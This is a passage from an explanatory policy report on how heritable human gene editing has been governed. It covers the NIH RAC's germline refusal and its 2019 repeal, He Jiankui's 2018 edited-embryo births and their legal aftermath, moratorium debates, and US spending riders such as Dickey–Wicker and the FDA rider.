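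The first baby conceived this way was born in 1997, and by 2001 there had been about 30, according to *Mitochondrial Modification Techniques and Ethical Issues*, a review article. Relias Media's *Have infertility specialists pushed the genetic envelope too far this time?* reported that 18 of them were conceived at Saint Barnabas Medical Center in New Jersey. Two fetuses had Turner syndrome, in which a girl lacks all or part of one X chromosome. One pregnancy ended in miscarriage and the other in abortion. Doctors diagnosed one child with a pervasive developmental disorder at 18 months. These numbers are too small to show that the technique caused these conditions, but the clinics had tried it on women before anyone had done much animal research.

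The Saint Barnabas clinic publicized its results in spring 2001, which prompted the government's response, according to California Healthline's *FDA to Regulate Gene-Manipulating Fertility Treatments*. On July 6 the FDA (2001) wrote to researchers and clinics claiming jurisdiction over treatments that transfer genetic material other than by joining the nuclei of egg and sperm. The letter specifically included transfers of egg cytoplasm. Clinics needed the FDA's agreement to perform further transfers, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Ooplasmic Transfer*.

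At a public meeting in May 2002, FDA staff described the technique as "de facto germ line gene transfer" and said the agency would not permit it without more preclinical work. The Center for Genetics and Society's *FDA acknowledges dangers of "de facto germline gene transfer" in fertility treatment* reports that the staff cited the shortage of animal studies and the Turner syndrome cases, which had come from only 13 pregnancies in one study. The FDA required its approval for the procedure and then declined to give it, though some later writers call this a ban. Clinics in other countries, including India, continued to offer the procedure.

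The clinics used no recombinant DNA and had no reason to ask the RAC, so these births don't show that anyone defied it. But they show that the public could learn little from the refusal about whether Americans were making heritable genetic changes. Doctors started making them as soon as they had a simple method and willing patients, and the FDA sent its letter about four years after the first birth.

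### Gene transfer in the womb

In July 1998 Anderson, who had edited the refusal thirteen years earlier, and Esmail Zanjani of the Veterans Hospital in Reno, Nevada, submitted two preliminary plans to the RAC for putting genes into fetuses. One was for a severe inherited immune deficiency and the other for alpha thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. Both were meant to be somatic, but genes delivered so early in development might also reach the cells that later become eggs or sperm. The RAC therefore had to decide what to do about a proposal close to the germline changes it refused to consider.

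The RAC received more than 70 letters of protest, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *In Utero Somatic Gene Transfer Proposals*. The center campaigns against germline engineering and saw the plans as an attempt to "force the debate" about it. NIH held a two-day conference in January 1999, and three working groups reported to the RAC. In March the RAC's members agreed unanimously that any gene transfer in the womb was "premature".

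This statement, described earlier, listed the evidence the RAC wanted first. Besides studies of delivery, toxicity and fetal development, the RAC wanted researchers to understand how the particular disease caused damage. Anderson and Zanjani therefore knew what kind of research might change the committee's mind, whereas someone who wanted to correct a gene in an embryo did not.

The RAC's conditions, however, did not specify how efficient delivery had to be, how much toxicity was acceptable, or how much better treatment before birth had to be than treatment afterward. In July 2016 Collins told the National Academies committee that general progress had settled some of the issues from 1999, but that others remained, including the risks to the fetus and the pregnant woman and the chance of accidental germline changes. The policy on treatment before birth stayed in the guidelines until 2019,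 when NIH deleted it along with the germline refusal, so listing the necessary evidence had not led NIH to lift it any sooner.

### Did the refusal hold for 34 years?

The two-line policy, written over lunch, lasted from May 1985 to April 2019, just short of 34 years. A refusal can last because it restrains people or because nobody is able to break it, and for most of that time there is little evidence that this one restrained anyone.

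It is unclear whether anyone ever submitted a germline proposal. Walters and colleagues, who follow the policy through committee minutes and official notices, mention none. A lack of applications could mean that the policy deterred researchers, who had little reason to write a proposal they knew the RAC would not read, or that researchers were not interested.

For most of the period, scientists were a long way from being able to do the work responsibly, and Hatfield's 1983 prediction was decades early. Walters and colleagues call the gene transfer methods of the 1980s and 1990s "relatively crude". In Kahn's judgment, even somatic treatment had achieved only limited success by 2009, although doctors could choose which cells to treat and mistakes would not be inherited. In its 1999 statement on gene transfer in the womb, the RAC was still asking for basic evidence that genes would reach the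 right cells.

CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made it much easier to change a chosen piece of DNA. The RAC had already reviewed somatic trials that used an older gene-editing method, zinc finger nucleases, before it discussed the first CRISPR trial in people in June 2016. But CRISPR made germline editing a practical possibility, so the RAC's refusal now limited work that researchers could otherwise have attempted.

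In a public statement of April 28, 2015, on NIH funding for gene editing in human embryos, Collins cited the RAC's refusal to consider germline proposals as one of three grounds for opposing germline editing. The others were that Congress had barred NIH from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and that no one could lawfully proceed in the United States without applying to the FDA. The RAC's refusal was the weakest of the three as an obstacle to laboratory work, because it defined a germline alteration by the aim of changing what offspring inherit. A scientist who edited an embryo without ever intending to implant it arguably had no such aim.

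By 2016 Congress had also used a spending condition to stop the FDA from considering applications to edit embryos for pregnancy. CRISPR had been available for only about four years before that, and even then a clinic needed the FDA's permission. The RAC's refusal may well have discouraged university scientists during those years, but it was never the only thing stopping them.

### Winding up the RAC

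NIH ended the refusal as part of a decision about paperwork. It had asked the Institute of Medicine whether gene transfer still needed special review, and the institute's committee concluded in *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) that it usually did not. The committee reasoned that researchers now knew much more about the risks and that "regulation without benefit is unnecessary and burdensome". It recommended that the RAC review a trial only if other bodies could not do so adequately and the trial involved something truly new, such as the first use in people of a new way of delivering genes. The NIH director could make exceptions for trials that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

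NIH adopted this advice in March 2016. According to NIH (2019), the RAC had historically reviewed about 20 percent of trials in public, but only 1 percent met the new criteria. In *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018), NIH cited the small number of reviews as a reason to stop them. One commenter objected that RAC members might have chosen more trials if NIH had let them. The objection is fair because NIH had taken over the selection and then treated the small number of trials it selected as evidence of low demand.

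NIH also argued that its oversight duplicated work done elsewhere. Gene transfer researchers had to report to both NIH and the FDA, which people running other kinds of clinical trial did not, and a public database now listed trials of every kind. Jeffrey Kahn and Anna Mastroianni, who had both served on the RAC, were sympathetic. Their paper *Sunset on the RAC* suggested that it might be time to end the extra oversight, since gene transfer had become more predictable and such oversight should end when it has done its job. But it also pointed out that nobody had worked out how to decide when the job was done, and warned that without clear criteria, people would be more reluctant to set up special oversight for the next technology.

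Critics replied that the RAC met in public, while the FDA and the local committees met in private. PRIM&R, an organization for people who work in research ethics, argued that public review let people debate whether certain research, such as germline editing, should begin at all. In a comment published by NIH (2018), the parent of a trial participant recalled reading in RAC minutes that an FDA representative had said "my superiors answer to industry". The parent believed the FDA had data that should have stopped the trial before it reached the dose their son received.

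The case for public scrutiny is strong, but germline editing is an awkward example to support it. The RAC had promised not to consider germline proposals, so it had never publicly debated a particular one. PRIM&R wanted the RAC to keep its power of review partly so that it could review germline proposals, which the RAC's own policy ruled out.

NIH received 43 comments, few of which supported or opposed the whole plan. On April 26, 2019, it deleted all of Appendix M, including the germline refusal. Its notice discussed the duties of local biosafety committees at length but did not mention germline changes. When commenters asked for guidance on CRISPR, NIH replied that this was outside the scope of the revision. NIH renamed the RAC the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging biotechnologies, without reviewing individual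 gene transfer trials.

The United States no longer had a public body whose job included considering proposals for germline changes, or declining to. NIH had not announced that such changes were now acceptable, and the spending condition on the FDA still blocked them. In 2021, LeRoy Walters, who had chaired the group that wrote the 1985 refusal, and his colleagues proposed replacing it with case-by-case review. An FDA advisory committee would meet in public three times a year to assess the safety of genome editing, and a bioethics commission appointed by the president would judge whether there was enough social agreement to begin. The secretary of health would then approve or reject each proposal.

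## The birth of gene-edited children in China in 2018

In November 2018, five months before NIH deleted its germline refusal, He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born as a result. He was a 34-year-old biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He had earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and worked at Stanford. After returning to China in 2012, he founded a DNA-sequencing company with help from a city program to attract researchers. Much of what outsiders know about the experiment comes from *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019), published in the journal *Science*.

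### The experiment

He Jiankui wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. A child without the working protein would be much less likely to catch the virus, and could pass this protection on to their own children. He looked for couples with fertility problems in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Clinics can wash the virus out of semen before in vitro fertilization (IVF), so the babies did not need the edit to avoid catching HIV from their fathers. He Jiankui hoped to protect them later in life and to spare them the stigma their fathers had suffered. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised his company, told him that the edit met no real medical need and would add to the fear of HIV that caused the stigma.

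He Jiankui started the project in June 2016 and raised the money himself, according to *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on a provincial government inquiry. In January 2017 he told a meeting of scientists and ethicists in Berkeley that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he asked a private hospital in Shenzhen for permission to create gene-edited babies.

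The application, dated March 7, 2017, promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera, and compared the project to IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. It carried the signatures of seven members of the hospital's ethics committee, whose chairman had once been a director of He Jiankui's company. When the news broke, the hospital said the committee had never met about the project. According to China Daily, the hospital's general manager said all the members denied signing, although the signatures looked like theirs. Sixth Tone's *First Gene-Edited Babies Prompt Official Investigation in China* (2018) reported that the city's medical ethics authority had not received an application either.

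The Guangdong investigators concluded that the approval was forged, and a court later agreed. Cohen points out that the investigators released no proof and did not give their names. He Jiankui's eventual guilty plea makes the finding more credible, but outsiders have never been able to examine the evidence.

He Jiankui found volunteers through an AIDS advocacy group in Beijing. On June 10, 2017, he and a colleague took the first two couples through the consent forms in a 50-minute meeting. According to one form, the technique might produce a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS". People with HIV could not have fertility treatment in China, so he had other people take the blood tests in the men's place. Eight couples eventually enrolled. One couple dropped out, five did not conceive, and two women became pregnant.

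The first transfer of an edited embryo failed. The twins' mother received two edited embryos in late March or early April 2018 and gave birth in October, according to an account published by Stanford Law School. A third child, from the second pregnancy, had been born by the trial in December 2019.

On November 28, 2018, He Jiankui showed his data at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. One twin appeared to have edits in both of her copies of the CCR5 gene. The other had an unedited copy, so she would not be protected from HIV even if everything else had gone as planned. Scientists could not check these claims independently, and by August 2019 nobody had released any information about the twins' health.

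It is still unclear who funded the experiment. The investigators blamed He Jiankui alone, but the entry he submitted to a Chinese trial registry listed his university as the source of funds or materials, according to Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018). The university said it did not know about the project. BioEdge quotes a bioethicist, Jing-Bao Nie, who believed the government had encouraged the work, and a scientist, Mu-ming Poo, who would have been very surprised if the government had officially funded it. He Jiankui planned to make money afterward, and in August 2017 he asked an American consultant to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism".

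### Three documents in his way

In 2003, China's science and health ministries issued ethical guidelines for research on human embryonic stem cells. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), these prohibited clinical trials of heritable editing. The guidelines applied to He Jiankui, but breaking them carried no specific charge or sentence, and officials often punished violations of such rules with only a warning. The National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019) records that Renzong Qiu, a leading Chinese bioethicist, told the Hong Kong summit that the lack of penalties was a particular problem in China.

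Cohen describes the wording of such rules as "squishy" in some countries and says China's rules "arguably" prohibited the work, but the court found that He Jiankui knew he was violating state regulations. The substituted blood tests support that finding, at least for the rules on fertility clinics, since he would have had no reason to arrange them if he had thought his patients were eligible.

In December 2015, the organizers of the first international summit, held in Washington, said any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved its safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They also said that nobody should use edited embryos to establish a pregnancy. Their statement, published as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), was not binding, and it acknowledges that each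 nation has final authority over work in its jurisdiction. In Berkeley, He Jiankui spoke as though he agreed with the statement and used the word "irresponsible" himself.

In a February 2017 report, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" for serious diseases if they met strict criteria, which it called "necessarily vague". It also warned that the technique was not ready to be tried in people. The academies only advise, so the report did not bind He Jiankui, but he treated it as permission. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* reports that his ethics application said the academies had approved embryo editing for serious disease "for the first time".

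On the day the news broke, Alta Charo, a law professor who had worked on the report, asked He Jiankui over dinner in Hong Kong whether he understood the importance of its principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied. That is hard to believe, because the experiment met no compelling medical need and there were easier ways to prevent the disease. But no regulator was applying the criteria, so he could decide for himself whether he had met them.

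*Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR Babies' Experiment?* (Dickenson and Darnovsky, 2019) suggests that leading American and British scientists encouraged He Jiankui by what they said and did. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University, argues that these scientists failed to draw a clear enough red line. Richard Hynes, who co-wrote the report, thinks it is a stretch to say that anything in it gave He Jiankui license. Charo asks whether anyone can believe that he would have stopped if her committee had called for a moratorium.

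Charo is probably right that different wording in a foreign report would not have stopped He Jiankui, who was prepared to forge an ethics approval. But the project also depended on embryologists, clinic staff and advisers, and some of them might have refused to help, or told someone, if the academies had said plainly that nobody should create gene-edited children.

### Why American rules did not reach him

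Neither the RAC's refusal nor the FDA's authority extended to He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen and treated Chinese patients. NIH had withheld a grant from Martin Cline to punish him for treating patients abroad, but He Jiankui apparently had no American grants to withhold.

The closest American connection was Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice. Deem told the Associated Press that he had worked on the project and had been in China when some participants gave consent (*Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?*, 2018). Deem also held a small stake in He Jiankui's two companies. His lawyers later said that he had not met anyone whose embryos were edited. Rice said it had known nothing of his involvement and began an investigation. If Rice had sponsored the experiment, NIH's rules might have applied, but at most NIH could have withheld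 grants from Rice after learning of the experiment.

Using grants to control research leaves the same gap in China. According to Zou and colleagues, the agency that manages the country's research funds refuses to support heritable editing. But a scientist who raises his own money does not need its support.

The case is not a good example of "ethical dumping", the practice of taking experiments that researchers could not do in a strict country to a more lenient one, though some commentators call it that. He Jiankui was Chinese and had moved home in 2012, the year CRISPR was introduced, so he did not leave to avoid an American refusal. His business plans are better evidence that researchers seek out lenient rules. He considered basing the medical tourism company in Thailand because regulators there might be more lenient. In 2018 he also discussed opening a clinic in China with John Zhang, a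 New York fertility doctor who had gone to Mexico to use a form of mitochondrial replacement not allowed in the United States.

### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, has listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing before the public did. Cohen's account and AP's describe several of them:

| Person | What he knew | What he did |
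|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford | The plan, from early on, and the pregnancy | Advised against it, then urged him to get proper ethical approval; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
| William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist | The aim of editing embryos; later suspected an implantation | Spent many hours trying to slow him down |
| Matthew Porteus, a Stanford pediatrician who worked on the 2017 report | The plan and the supposed ethics approval | Rebuked him angrily and told him to consult senior colleagues in China |
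| Craig Mello | The pregnancy | Objected and asked not to be kept informed |
| Duanqing Pei, a Chinese stem cell scientist who also worked on the 2017 report | The implantation, according to two unnamed sources | Strongly criticized it |

Most of these men told He Jiankui they disapproved, but neither account describes any of them alerting a regulator. Porteus assumed he had talked He Jiankui out of it. Porteus told AP, "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry."

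Cohen dates their meeting to January 2018 and AP to February, but both dates are weeks before the transfer that led to the twins' birth. A call to the health ministry in Beijing, or just to the hospital named on the approval, might have exposed the forgery in time. Colleagues who first heard about the project in April, when He Jiankui told several of them about the pregnancy, could no longer prevent it.

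The scientists had no legal duty to report him and no obvious place to do it. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said their responsibility was ethical rather than legal. Hurlbut said people "weren't clear what to do". Stanford later cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus without publishing details of its review. Robert Pollack's private phone call objecting to the SV40 experiment had been enough because Paul Berg was willing to listen. When a scientist has already decided to ignore objections, colleagues need someone with authority to call.

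Xue and Shang (2022), in *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, still think that scientists could be the best reporters of misuse, though they concede that this failed here. The case supports at least part of their view, because colleagues knew about the project long before any official is known to have, and the failure was in reporting it. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, finds it inconceivable that the Chinese government did not know, given its surveillance and He Jiankui's lack of secrecy, but he offers no direct evidence.

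The public learned of the trial because a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found the description He Jiankui had posted in the Chinese trial registry. The registry had told He Jiankui on November 8, when the twins were about a month old, that the trial did not meet its requirements.

### Punishment and new laws in China

More than 120 Chinese scientists signed a public objection within a day of the news. The government ordered the team to stop work on November 29. The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019, after the Guangdong inquiry reported, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019).

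On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli, who worked at a medical institution in Guangdong, received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou received an 18-month suspended sentence and a fine of 500,000 yuan. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that the court heard the case in private and found that the three had acted for profit.

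The three were convicted of practicing medicine illegally, and the court noted that none of them had a doctor's license. A licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing might therefore have had a defense, but this is uncertain because the court published no explanation. Lei and Qiu (2020) complained in *Chinese Bioethicists* that even specialists in China learned of the sentence from Xinhua, whose report could be interpreted in several ways.

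China then made the act itself a crime. In May 2020 it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code. An amendment to the criminal law, adopted that December and in force from 2021, created an offense of illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos. Zou and colleagues summarize the combined effect as a ban on implanting edited human embryos in people or animals. The ban applies regardless of who paid for the work, and the authorities no longer need to show that the offender lacked a medical license.

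In July 2024 a national ethics committee in China issued guidelines for human genome editing research. They call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" at present. Regulators may consider it only when scientists have resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and weighed the risks and benefits against the alternatives, and when there is broad social consensus. These are almost the same conditions that the Washington summit set in 2015 and that He Jiankui ignored. China can also imprison people for implanting an edited embryo.

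The guidelines amount to a standing refusal with published conditions, which the RAC's germline policy never had. Zou and colleagues find the guidelines more supportive of scientific innovation than earlier Chinese policies. They also report that several agencies still share responsibility without a clear leader, and that members of hospital ethics committees still often hold other posts at the same hospital and have no relevant training.

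A recent death suggests that serious events in Chinese gene-editing trials can still stay hidden from the public for months. In July 2026, *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that a leading Chinese medical university was investigating the death of a young girl in an experimental trial. She was six and had died the year before, after treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. The treatment was somatic, so the embryo laws did not apply.

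### A moratorium or a path to trials

The organizers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment. Among its flaws they listed the weak medical reason for it, a poorly designed protocol and a lack of transparency. In the same statement, however, they said it was time to define a path toward clinical trials of germline editing. The three summits' positions were:

| Summit | Heritable editing | What should come first |
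|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2015 | "Irresponsible" | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, broad societal consensus, and regulatory oversight |
| Hong Kong, 2018 | "Irresponsible at this time" | A "translational pathway", with standards for laboratory evidence, accuracy, practitioners' competence and professional conduct |
| London, 2023 | "Unacceptable at this time" | Reasonable standards of safety and effectiveness, legal approval, and rigorous oversight |

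The organizers of the second and third international summits no longer required broad societal consensus. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organizers asked for attention to societal effects but expected public acceptance, and therefore policy, to vary by jurisdiction. In the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), the London organizers said that public debate was unfinished and still important, but they left consensus out of their minimum requirements.

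In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted laboratory research on embryos and somatic treatments to continue. *Adopt moratorium on heritable genome* (2019) argues that readers should have understood the 2015 statement to mean that nobody anywhere should proceed yet, and that events had shown it was inadequate. One reason it gives is that some commentators thought the 2017 report and the Hong Kong statement had weakened the need for consensus.

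George Daley of Harvard Medical School, who helped organize the Hong Kong summit, argued there that the risks and benefits were too unclear for trials to begin, but that a rigorous path to them could become essential to preventing irresponsible ones. Researchers and patients have less reason to seek out unlawful trials if they can see a route to lawful ones. In 2020 an international commission set up by American and British academies published 11 recommendations on how trials might eventually proceed. The next year the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

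Critics saw these steps as an endorsement of the goal. *Are we mapping a path to CRISPR babies?* (Hasson and Darnovsky, 2020) says that leading figures in the academies had objected to He Jiankui's timing and methods, but not to heritable editing itself. This is a fair reading of the Hong Kong statement, which says that germline editing could become acceptable if researchers addressed the risks and met further criteria. A determined scientist can also claim to have met the conditions of a published path, as He Jiankui had already done. A regulator that checks each step would remove this weakness, and he was able to certify himself because there was no such regulator.

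In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing, as the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced. Their members include companies and scientists who develop somatic treatments. Like the drafters of the RAC's refusal, the organizations may have wanted to keep public alarm about inherited changes from affecting their own work. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* reports that the call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

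The three groups reaffirmed their position in November 2025, after reports of commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal, and rejected the companies' claim that the technology was ready (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)). In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated the case for waiting at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. An end date is easy to announce, but those questions may still be unanswered when it arrives.

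### A failure of self-regulation?

After He Jiankui's talk in Hong Kong, the summit's chairman, the virologist David Baltimore, called the work irresponsible and said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The episode can also be read more favorably, since scientists condemned the work almost at once, a court imprisoned He Jiankui, China strengthened its laws, and no one is known to have repeated the experiment.

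Baltimore's description fits the period before the births. Dozens of people knew, including several leading scientists, and the experiment went ahead. The swift response doesn't refute his description, because it came too late for the children and because a court, not the profession, imposed its most forceful part, the prison sentence. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, says the profession can punish people who break its rules by ostracizing them or by refusing to publish, employ or fund them. Of these, only refusing someone a job or funding is likely to stop an experiment beforehand, and He Jiankui already had both.

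The response may have deterred others. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who openly wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, has not done so because the Russian authorities have not approved it. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and has resumed editing embryos, but he said in 2024 that he would use only nonviable ones, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *In his own words* (2024). Condemnation alone would be a weaker deterrent. According to AP, critics also denounced Robert Edwards for announcing the first IVF birth in 1978, but the work later won a Nobel Prize, which He Jiankui's ethics application mentioned.

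No further births from edited embryos had come to light by early December 2026. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, looking back on three summits they helped organize in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, also knew of no further attempts, but were reluctant to credit the summit statements. The technical difficulty of the work may explain the lack of attempts as much as the statements do. In June 2026 scientists reported editing single-cell human embryos in the laboratory, and Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates*", described fears that this would lead to births. The method corrected some mutations but created others, according to an ISCT summary.

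The absence of known births is also weaker evidence than it sounds. He Jiankui wanted publicity, so he posted his trial in a public registry, hired a publicist and gave AP an exclusive. A clinic that edited embryos for paying customers would have strong reason to keep quiet, and so would the parents.

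## Spending conditions and the US bar on edited embryos

The United States has no permanent law against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has relied on appropriations riders, which are conditions attached to spending laws. They lapse unless Congress renews them. The Dickey–Wicker amendment denies federal money to research that destroys human embryos, and another rider stops the FDA from considering trials of heritable editing. In 2014, the White House similarly stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. All three measures restrict only government spending, but the FDA rider can stop even a company that has never had a grant.

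| Measure | What federal money may not support | Can someone with private money go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Dickey–Wicker amendment, since 1996 | Research that creates or destroys human embryos | Yes, unless state law forbids it |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017 | New projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious | Yes, though the White House asked everyone to stop |
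| FDA rider, since the 2016 budget | FDA staff acknowledging an application for a trial involving heritable changes to embryos | No, because the trial needs the FDA's permission |

### Embryo research without federal money

In 1994 a panel advising NIH recommended federal funding for some research on human embryos. Congress responded in January 1996 with the Dickey–Wicker amendment, which it has renewed every year since. The amendment bars federal funding for creating embryos for research and, in the wording that Walters and colleagues quote, for "research in which human embryos are destroyed".

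NIH soon enforced the spending condition. In 1996 it cut ties with Mark Hughes, a geneticist at Georgetown University who had used NIH-supported staff and equipment to test embryos for inherited disease. Hughes moved to Detroit and continued his work with private money.

The amendment also covered less than some of its supporters wanted. Government lawyers concluded in 1999 that NIH could fund research on embryonic stem cells as long as someone else paid to extract the cells, the step that destroys the embryo. Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells challenged this reading. A judge halted the funding in 2010, but an appeals court soon let it resume and in 2012 ruled for the government.

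Embryo editing went ahead on private money. In 2017 Hong Ma, Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University published the best-known American experiment. They fertilized healthy donors' eggs with sperm from a man who had one faulty copy of MYBPC3, a gene whose mutations can dangerously thicken the heart muscle. Without editing, about half the embryos would have been expected to inherit the fault. When the team injected CRISPR along with the sperm, 42 of 58 embryos, or 72 percent, appeared to be free of it. The team did not try to start a pregnancy. The university and private foundations paid for the American work, so Dickey–Wicker did not apply.

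Other scientists, including Dieter Egli of Columbia University, doubted that all those embryos had been repaired. If CRISPR had deleted a large piece of the father's chromosome, a standard test would find only the mother's healthy copy, and the embryo would look corrected. NIH could not have paid for the follow-up experiments on embryos either.

Private funding still matters. *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* (Dattaro, 2026) covered an American team's use of a more precise technique on embryos not meant for pregnancy. In NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025), Paula Amato, who works with Mitalipov, said that NIH doesn't typically support embryo research and that technology investors' money would be welcome. Dickey–Wicker has probably slowed the field, but it has also given more influence to funders who may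 want to see edited babies born. As Kahn warned, a government can lose oversight of work it declines to fund.

### The pause on dangerous virus experiments

In this debate, gain-of-function research means changing a virus in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists may do this to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams announced that they had adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had a series of safety lapses. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were potentially exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus.

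That October the White House stopped new federal funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked all scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, but it could not require those with private funding to do so.

When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had granted exceptions letting ten of them resume before it was over, five on influenza and five on MERS. The policy allowed exceptions for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and the MERS projects show why this was useful. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so to test vaccines and drugs, researchers wanted to adapt the virus until it made mice ill. On a literal reading, that meant making it more harmful in a mammal.

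The phrase "reasonably anticipated" caused more lasting trouble. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, whether the pause covered its plan to build hybrid bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. EcoHealth argued it did not, and NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original. For years, NIH officials maintained that the agency had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress in 2024 that it had done so in the generic sense of the term, but not under the narrower definition that governed funding.

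The difficulty is that both statements can be true. Under a definition based on expected results, the applicant and the funder must predict what an experiment will do, and both have an interest in predicting that it will be harmless. The RAC's definition of a germline change depended on what the scientist was trying to do, which is easier to establish beforehand.

In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, which was meant to last only until officials had a new policy. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it with case-by-case review of proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

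On May 5, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries judged to lack adequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Its definition of such research was much broader than the one used in 2014. It could apply to any infectious agent or toxin, and it included making a microbe resistant to treatment or helping it evade immunity. A grantee who broke the rules could lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years, whereas NIH had withheld a single grant from Martin Cline.

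The order also addressed research done without federal money, which the 2014 pause had not covered. It gave officials 180 days to propose a strategy for controlling this research and told them to ask for legislation wherever they lacked the authority, which suggests that the government considered grant conditions insufficient.

NIH asked its grantees to identify affected projects by the end of June 2025 and then suspended work on dozens. Some involved tuberculosis, although the argument had started over engineered flu strains. The White House was supposed to finish its replacement policy within 120 days but missed the September 2025 deadline. Scientists therefore had to stop work under a broad definition before the government issued the detailed rules meant to explain it.

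### An application the FDA may not acknowledge

A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product in people must first apply to the FDA, even if it receives no public money. If the FDA does nothing for 30 days after receiving the application, the trial may begin. So if Congress had done no more than forbid the FDA to spend money reviewing applications to edit embryos, an application might have taken effect without review.

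The rider avoids this problem by forbidding the FDA to use its funds to acknowledge an application for research in which a human embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a ...". Any such application is "deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never start. The rider also bars the exemption the company needs for its trial from going into effect.

Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* calls the measure the Aderholt Amendment, after the representative who introduced it, and says it is roughly 100 words long. Congress first passed it in December 2015 as part of the 2016 budget.

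The FDA rider gets its force from older drug laws that require approval. Someone who breaks those laws can go to prison for up to a year, or up to three years if they meant to defraud or mislead. The rider puts a spending condition on the only agency that can grant approval, while Dickey–Wicker puts one on researchers, who can look for another funder. Courts have upheld the FDA's authority over treatments made by processing a patient's own cells, although those cases did not involve embryos.

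A company can still edit embryos in a laboratory with private money, because the rider applies only to trials that need the FDA's permission. If the rider lapsed, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would still require that permission, but the FDA could approve or reject each application, so case-by-case review would replace the standing refusal.

Congress nearly dropped the rider in 2019. A House subcommittee left it out of the draft budget in May, and the full committee put it back in June. The rider needs a majority in Congress every year, whereas the RAC's refusal stayed in force through decades of inattention.

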